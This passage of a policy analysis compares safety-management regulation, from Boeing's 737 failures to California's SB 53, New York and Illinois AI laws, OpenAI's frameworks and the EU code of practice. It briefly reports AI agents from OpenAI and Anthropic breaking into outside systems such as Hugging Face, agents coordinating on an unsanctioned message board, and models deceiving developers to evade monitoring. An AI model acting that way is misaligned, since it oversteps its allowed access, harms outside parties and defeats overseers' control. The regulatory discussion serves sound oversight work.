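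The most interesting change is a rule Boeing calls "move ready". A 737 may not go to the next position on the line until workers have reached set milestones, unless Boeing has carried out a safety risk assessment and has a plan to contain the risk. This links the safety management system to a decision that costs money, which the earlier version seems to have done only inconsistently. The panel had found detailed procedures for applying the system to product safety decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. For example, Boeing did not assess the risk of replacing experienced workers who had left during the pandemic with many people who had never worked in manufacturing.

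In June 2025 the NTSB made 19 new recommendations. Those listed in its *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* include an independent panel on safety culture across Boeing's commercial aircraft business and a revised risk process that finds root causes and checks whether remedies work. That September the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in the months around the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 the member had judged noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged conduct dates from the period the expert panel was studying and is the kind of pressure its interviewees feared. In October the FAA nevertheless raised the limit on 737 production from 38 a month to 42. Boeing has until May 2027 to comply with the new rule, so the compulsory version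 of the system has hardly been tested.

### When planning rules work

Boeing is one company, and an unusual one. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, is the standard account of when rules of this kind are appropriate. Prescriptive rules suit similar firms, and performance standards suit results that a regulator can easily measure. Management-based regulation makes most sense when firms differ and results are hard to measure, as with contamination in food plants. Even then, the regulator must be able to tell whether a firm's plan is serious.

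Aircraft safety partly fits this description. Crashes are too rare to measure safety from year to year, and a manufacturer knows its factory better than the FAA does. But an inspector can easily and definitively check whether four bolts are present. For that hazard, a fixed inspection may work better than any amount of planning, and Boeing has since introduced one for the door plugs.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is probably the best-known test of whether planning rules reduce harm. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would cut toxic pollution, though the laws generally let factories decide whether to carry out their plans. Bennear compared changes in reported releases at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others.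 She could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

This is a large reduction for a law that requires only a plan. The comparison has weaknesses, since factories reported their own releases, and states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The effect may have faded because factories made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them, in which case the benefit was real but stopped growing. Or planning may have turned into routine paperwork, which would be a concern for a permanent rule.

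The result also may not carry over well to rare disasters. A factory can see in its accounts the money it saves by wasting less solvent, but a prevented accident doesn't appear there. Reviewing the evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012, Matthew Thomas found 37 relevant studies of safety management systems, only 14 of which concerned systems meant to prevent rare, severe accidents. Companies with well-run systems tended to have better safety records, but researchers disagreed about which parts helped. The US National Academies also found the evidence hard to assess in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), because catastrophes happen too rarely for a simple count to show whether a rule works. In a 2021 review of company compliance systems, Coglianese and Jennifer Nash saw signs of modest benefits but stressed that managers' commitment matters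 a great deal. That makes it hard to tell how much the systems themselves help, since committed managers might have run safer companies anyway.

### Paper systems and weak inspectors

Critics of mandated systems say that a company can have one on paper without changing its decisions. A 2012 study by John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, comes close to testing this. It examined what happened after inspectors in California penalised employers under a state rule requiring a written programme for preventing injuries, including regular inspections, training and accident investigations. Injuries did not measurably fall at employers cited only for lacking the written programme, but injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years at those cited for a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating an accident. These employers weren't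 a random sample, but the difference is what one would expect if documents alone do little.

Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found something similar in Australian mining in 2009. Large companies issued the same safety system to all their mines. It worked at some, but at others, where workers and middle managers distrusted head office, people followed it only as a formality.

Boeing's case partly supports the critics. The company had manuals, a portal, a policy signed by its executives and the FAA's acceptance, but people building the aircraft couldn't say what the system was. Still, the system didn't exist only on paper. It led Boeing to open an assessment of the right process three months before workers left out the bolts, although it moved much more slowly than the production line.

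Defenders reply that Boeing's case shows weak oversight rather than a flaw in this kind of rule. The FAA did not inspect the system and assigned only five inspectors to 737 production. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told CBS News that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA. Good evidence from elsewhere suggests that inspection matters. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that workplaces California's safety agency randomly chose for inspection later had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces it did not choose.

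The reply is right about the safety management system, but it is not a full explanation, because Boeing's separate quality system was compulsory and the FAA had approved its manual. In the year to September 2023, inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None specifically mentioned the removal instruction, although the inspectors knew it had a history of trouble. More visits of the same kind might not have helped. The NTSB put much of the blame on how the FAA planned its audits and kept its records, which made recurring problems hard to see. The agency normally destroyed its records of violations five years after closing a case.

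In September 2023, an inspector could instead have taken one employee's report about removals and asked what Boeing had changed because of it. The truthful answer would have been that an assessment was under way, and the inspector could then have asked what would protect the next aircraft in the meantime.

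## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have prescribed how the largest AI developers guard against catastrophes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that the bill would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and would have clarified the companies' liability for harm caused by their technology. Several of the biggest developers fought the bill. Other critics feared it would crush the community that builds on openly published models, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

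Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used for dangerous or sensitive work. The rules might miss a small model running part of a power grid but cover a large one answering customers' questions. He also feared for "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". This second reason probably mattered more, because the law he signed a year later also selects developers by computing power but requires much less of them.

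After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group reported in June 2025, and in September Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both this bill and the vetoed one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened Senate Bill 53.

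### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

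A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. Some are technical, such as how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies if so, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Others are internal safety procedures, including how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, how it responds to serious incidents, and how it makes sure its staff follow the framework.

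The word "approaches" gives companies wide discretion. A company could write that its chief executive reviews every assessment alone on the morning of the release, and it would have described its approach. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company can also replace its plan, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification.

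The rules on incidents are stricter about time but narrow about what counts. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four things qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
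- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported any injuries from the July attack on Hugging Face, and it presumably cost far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only under the fourth heading, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that used an unsanctioned message board were deceiving the company or just escaping its notice. An engineer who found that a model had quietly exchanged data with an outside server would probably not have a reportable incident.

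A large developer must also send the same office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model in April, so a model's whole period of secret use can fall between two summaries. They suggest that companies instead write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would cover harm by the model itself and harm by a malicious employee, and set out the means, motive and opportunity for each.

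### The anonymous channel

SB 53 does require every large company to have one internal function, an anonymous channel through which employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers or violations. To use it, they need only believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

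Companies can otherwise design the channel as they like. Having to provide one is still a real change for some of them, since Stelling and colleagues had found no arrangement for reporting breaches in the frameworks of Google DeepMind or Meta. The updates would have been useful at Boeing, where reports about the removal instruction accumulated for years. But a company could comply by telling an employee every month that the investigation continues, and nobody who receives a report has to stop anything.

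The law also protects these employees from retaliation. If one of them shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who reads training logs to make the model faster may not qualify, even if she is the first to see such an incident. If she doesn't, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

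Under SB 53, only the attorney general can fine a company for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements about its safety or breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It also adds deadlines for reporting rare events and a reporting channel, but it gives nobody the authority to stop work and leaves the review of risky decisions to each company.

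### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators first passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Delaney and colleagues describe the text of the two laws as "substantially identical". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

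The terms Hochul announced still differ from California's law in some ways. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. They also create an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office would deal with the same few companies all year, so it should become better at reading their frameworks than prosecutors who read one only when something has gone wrong.

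Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses a weakness of the other two laws, which is that the public can read a company's framework but can't tell whether the company follows it. Auditors with access to staff and records can check. Audits do less about weak promises, because if auditors judge a company against its own framework, one that promised little will pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

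Under the June 2025 version of New York's bill, accredited colleges and universities would not have counted as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption might not have helped a university that sold access to its model. Legislators presumably wanted to spare scholars duties written for companies. Ellen Roche's death shows that academic research can be dangerous too, so the exemption makes most sense while universities can't train the most capable models.

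California's law has no such clause. The omission matters little for now, because few if any universities could pay for a training run above the threshold. A university that did might well count as a large developer, since many research universities take in more than $500 million a year. The same law includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be housed in the University of California if possible, which suggests that legislators thought of universities mainly as institutions that needed help.

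In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), welcomed the three states' legislation as progress towards a common baseline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the company's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base a national law on what the states have done. A company that operates nationwide has good reason to want one set of rules, but a national law modelled on SB 53 would make only the duty to publish uniform, not the safety procedures themselves.

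### Two frameworks at OpenAI

A company that can be fined for breaking its own safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI is the best test so far of whether companies do this, because it has one framework written for its own purposes and another written for regulators.

The older one is the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. The newer one is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company has designated as the framework that California's law requires. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the European Union's code of practice calls for. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, calls the new document "watered-down". It gives four reasons:

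- Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stops developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. The new document lacks this commitment.
- The older framework provides for outside parties to run evaluations and test safeguards. In the new one, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.
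- The older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The new one does not.
- The older framework covers models that only OpenAI's staff use, while the new one mostly covers models the company has released.

The text of the new document largely supports these complaints. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations now only inform a written justification for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate". The first complaint is slightly overstated, though, because OpenAI writes that a model may go on to further development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies some check before release. OpenAI clearly rules out deploying a model whose risk is too high, but it makes no equally clear promise to stop training one.

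OpenAI describes the two documents differently, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. It is sensible to separate them, since Californian and European law each define the covered models and risks in their own way. Partly for that reason, the new document covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. It also describes a plan for triaging and escalating incidents. But none of this explains why OpenAI writes "may" in the document it can be fined for breaking when it commits to more elsewhere.

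SB 53 still partly covers the Preparedness Framework, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general might have a case. That would be harder to prove than a breach of the designated framework, since he would have to show that the company had misled people, not just that it had failed to do what it wrote.

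According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised to update the stronger document before any model reached a critical level, because the current text specifies no safeguards for such models. In August the company announced that an update was coming, but it then designated GPT-6 Astra as critical in cyber capability without having made the update. The group is therefore comparing an ambitious document that OpenAI had let go out of date with a more modest one that the state can enforce directly.

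OpenAI is only one company, and nobody knows what it would have published without the law. The new document could reflect fear of fines, ordinary legal caution or the convenience of satisfying two governments at once. The fines are small, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass it and might help people who sue it. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document, which reads as if lawyers maintain it. A disclosure duty probably does the most good at companies that had published little, as California's legislators intended. OpenAI had already published a good deal, and the duty may have led it to produce a second, more careful text.

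### California's move towards required steps

Newsom changed his position in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. He signed two laws on auditing. Random Length News, reprinting his office's announcement, reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety, and that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to use these organisations or auditors. Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules by 16 November, including some he had vetoed two years earlier.

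California's Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The table compares the report's main proposals with the vetoed bill and the law now in force.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Report of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Duties to test models and reduce severe risks | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
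| Outside audits | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory, by licensed verifiers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No requirement | Developer must show that it can, and the state may order it |

The verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models throughout training and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters adds that the report's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and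 let the government limit that research.

A new shutdown power would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards. *Goss* similarly allows schools to remove a dangerous pupil first and hold a hearing later. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger had passed.

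The developer would still be responsible for acting first. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would have to work out with its cloud providers how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access, and independent technical bodies would test these arrangements regularly. These tests are probably the most useful of the proposed steps, because inspectors learn more from seeing a procedure carried out than from reading a committee's minutes.

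The state would often be too late to use its own power. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident can't shorten that week, and officials might not hear for another two days after the discovery. The power would be more useful if a company knew about a danger and refused to act, or if the danger lasted for weeks. The report also acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to shut down, so the power works best against companies that don't release their models for others to run.

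Newsom's objections from 2024 still apply to much of this. Compulsory standards could slow useful work, and a mistaken shutdown would cut off every customer who relied on the model. The state would need officials who could recognise compelling evidence within hours, which would be difficult for an emergency office. CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children. Its authors reply that licensed auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

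The evidence that developers could lose control of their agents changed, and perhaps the politics did too. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender with a mixed record on AI regulation. He presented his AI plan in Washington as a template for federal law, the same week California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety practices.

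The recommendations are not binding until legislators act. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November his administration had drafted a bill, and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. A month is very little time to write standards for every stage of a model's development. A statute could instead create the licences and the shutdown power and leave the standards to an agency, which could revise them more easily.

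Even the full plan would leave many decisions to the companies. They would have to meet a standard, give a verifier access and prove that they could stop a model. But the proposals mostly concern what outsiders can check or order, so each company could still decide which staff review a release and how an engineer raises concerns with the board.

### Who chooses the auditor

The case for private verifiers, like that for management-based regulation, starts from how little regulators know compared with the companies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins and one of the four experts behind the November report, has proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to pay these regulators to oversee them. The regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the goals.

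AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts that this model is spreading but objects to how legislators have designed it. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. In these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. A verifier that delays a profitable release may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, so competition could lower standards.

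Auditors already feel some of that pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies will keep working with them. METR is a nonprofit, so the pressure evidently doesn't depend on a profit motive. Even an evaluator with principled staff can't evaluate a company's models after losing access to them.

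The November report suggests that California consider having officials assign verifiers to developers. Developers could still pay, but a verifier would no longer lose work by displeasing one of them. The main problem seems to be that the company paying the verifier also chooses it, and this change would end that. However, officials would have to judge which verifier could understand a particular model, and they would have few organisations to choose from. A licensing official who took independence seriously might even have to exclude METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, because of its staff's ties to AI companies.

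AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake when judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and it could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are none for the catastrophes these laws address. An insurer's losses are also capped by the policy limit. If that limit were $1 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurance looks more promising for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which are smaller, have already happened more than once and cause losses that an insurer can estimate.

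## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union regulates companies' internal arrangements more extensively than California, New York or Illinois does. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

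The Act does not specify who inside a company should do this work, or in what order. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, provides much of this detail. Independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments and names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

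### What signing brings

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, has to prove its compliance in one of those other ways.

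Signing the code is not a complete defence either because, according to the chapter, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories therefore get less protection than companies that follow an official European standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the Act. That would probably be awkward to argue, since the Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to comply.

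### From a risk to a decision

A signatory must write a safety framework that defines tiers of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

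These steps are required, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the last one. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must justify its criteria. By the time it releases the model, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it reached its decision.

Other steps leave less room for interpretation:

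- The Model Report must contain at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.
- The company must review its framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, and record any departures from it and the reasons for them.
- After a serious incident, the company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

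The cybersecurity deadline would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It depends only on whether a model's involvement led to a serious breach, so it would not have mattered whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, which is the source of doubt under SB 53.

A training run that only exchanged data with an outside server would more likely be a near miss, which a company does not have to report. But if the near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must review its framework without waiting for the annual review.

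The code also limits how far a company can weaken its own rules. A signatory may rewrite its framework, but the new version must be at least "state of the art", and the company must record how and why it changed. That standard is vague, but it gives the AI Office grounds to object to a rewrite. SB 53 requires only that the company publish the change and a justification.

### Who holds which responsibility

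Commitment 8 covers the people who carry out these steps and divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The table shows an arrangement that the code treats as sufficient, and the lighter version for small and medium-sized firms.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Sufficient arrangement | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | One board member |
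| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to their managers | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | An executive, who may also run research or products |
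| Assurance | Telling the board whether the procedures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the procedures itself |

Every signatory must assign all four functions but can distribute them to suit its own structure. The arrangement in the third column is optional. A company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for its risks, counts as having fulfilled the measure, while a company that chooses another design must be ready to defend it. Gomez and colleagues point out that this leaves the sourcing and structure of the assurance function to the company. The basic rule mentions internal auditors only "if available", and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored made little or no provision for them.

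The optional arrangement is sensible. A head of research who wants to train a model quickly must also answer for the danger the model creates and can't leave that to the safety team. Another executive, who has no product to launch, checks the work, and a third person tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs.

None of these people automatically has the authority to order a stop. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks binds the company as a whole. If the chief risk officer thinks a training run should end and the head of research disagrees, Commitment 8 doesn't specify whose view prevails. The AI Office may read in the Model Report, perhaps months later, how the company resolved the disagreement.

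Boards must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is useful because safety testers often need the same chips as product teams. The code sets no minimum amounts, so a company could meet this requirement with a generous budget or a fairly thin one.

### A healthy risk culture

Signatories must also "promote a healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. The code gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

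- Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
- People can question decisions about risk.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward recklessness.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know where to report concerns and are comfortable doing so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
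- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- Nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true.

Boeing's case shows why the surveys and the use of reporting channels deserve attention. An inspector who checked only how Boeing allocated responsibilities might have been satisfied, but one who asked factory workers what a safety management system was would have quickly found the problem.

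However, the seven items are only examples, not required functions or steps. A signatory could send the annual reminder, skip the survey and argue that it had promoted a healthy culture in its own way. It would be easy to make the survey compulsory, and an AI Office official could learn more from its results than from an organisation chart. But, as Fuller would have expected, it would be harder to make people care about the answers.

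### Room for difference

Commitment 8 resembles the principles-first approach of Schuett and colleagues, one of whom, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that worked on the chapter. Its principle is that somebody must hold each responsibility, and its optional arrangement gives cautious companies something closer to a rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes further, providing sample text based mainly on the chapter. Companies that copy it may end up with similar procedures even though the code does not require uniformity.

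The code also encourages signatories to find better methods. If a company can show that a more efficient alternative is at least as safe, the code treats it as an advance that others should consider adopting. Smaller firms can use the lighter arrangements in the table, put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators.

A different concession applies to models that resemble one already assessed. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

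1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant tests than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. Nothing else known about it suggests a materially greater risk.

The company can then skip outside evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the Model Report updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. These exemptions avoid reviewing a minor variant from scratch, a familiar complaint about ethics boards. They give little relief to a company releasing its most capable model yet, because that model's scores will be higher.

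A model released before July 2025 can serve as the safe model in the comparison even if it never went through the code's full assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is a weakness, since the company may be unaware of problems only because nobody looked very hard for them.

### Who signed and who refused

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's list shows that 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the 21 probably don't train models powerful enough for the Safety and Security chapter to matter. The chapter's chairs wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they had drafted it for about five to 15 companies.

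xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. When it signed, xAI expressed support for AI safety but called the code's copyright provisions an over-reach. Its choice is mildly helpful to supporters of common safety procedures, since the company accepted the part of the code that interferes most with its internal decisions.

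Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken a "wrong path", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. It also complained that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act. The last complaint has some basis, because the code mentions a chief risk officer and anonymous staff surveys and the Act doesn't. But the code makes neither compulsory, and a company that dislikes its measures can propose others.

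The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had also not signed by January 2026, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If they offer sufficiently capable models in the EU, they have the same duties under the Act as the signatories, though their internal procedures may be quite different.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

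The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The fines are for breaking the Act rather than the code itself, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

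Officials used the mildest of these powers when they sent information requests in late August 2026. A signatory should be able to answer such a request fairly easily, because the code requires it to keep records of its evaluations, safeguards and key risk-management decisions. Meta has no such obligation under the code, so officials may have to ask it more questions to learn the same things. Officials could also use these requests to test Commitment 8 by asking what safety concern last reached the board and what the board did about it.

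### The complaint about detail

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, criticise the AI Act for specifying governance and oversight processes in too much detail. Regulators can easily check whether a company ran a test or completed a document, so compliance tends to become box-ticking. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how well legislators predicted which processes would prevent harm. They also think the Act covers both too much and too little. A requirement that works for credit scoring at a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a social network, while dangers that nobody foresaw in 2024 may fall outside the strictest duties.

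Microsoft, which signed the code, funded the research, although the authors take responsibility for their views. Their paper also covers the whole Act, including its rules for businesses that use AI. The complaint about poor fit is weaker against the Safety and Security chapter, because the handful of companies that train the most capable models differ from one another far less than banks and social networks do. The chapter also relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and companies must interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. This helps with dangers that nobody predicted, but it leaves some uncertainty about what the AI Office will accept.

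The point about ticking boxes is harder to answer. An inspector can confirm that a company has a chief risk officer who doesn't run research, but one whom nobody consults would pass the same inspection. Reed and colleagues add that regulation can discourage good monitoring, because a company that watches its systems closely produces evidence that regulators later use against it. To reduce this fear, the code doesn't treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may not reassure a company's lawyers, since the AI Office would still have the facts in the report.

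Defenders reply that developers helped to write the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The experts collected comments on successive drafts, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promised further workshops with developers. Delaney and colleagues also describe extensive input from AI companies.

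Developers' involvement in drafting the code makes unworkable measures less likely and brings the code closer to the kind of rule Fuller preferred, which people have helped to make themselves. It doesn't show that the measures prevent harm. Developers may know best which procedures would work, but they also know which would burden them least. The March 2025 draft contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. Some of that reduction may result from tidier drafting, so the numbers alone don't show that companies weakened the text.

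### Models that stay inside the company

Whether European law covers internal deployment is disputed. The Act requires developers to deal with risks from the development and use of their models, but Delaney and colleagues note that it doesn't specify whether use by the developer's own staff counts. Kwon and Casper find some support for coverage in the Act's rules on putting an AI system into service for a company's "own use". A developer that builds a new model into a coding tool for its engineers might be doing that. The main exception is for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, so a company would have trouble relying on it if the tool also wrote code for commercial products.

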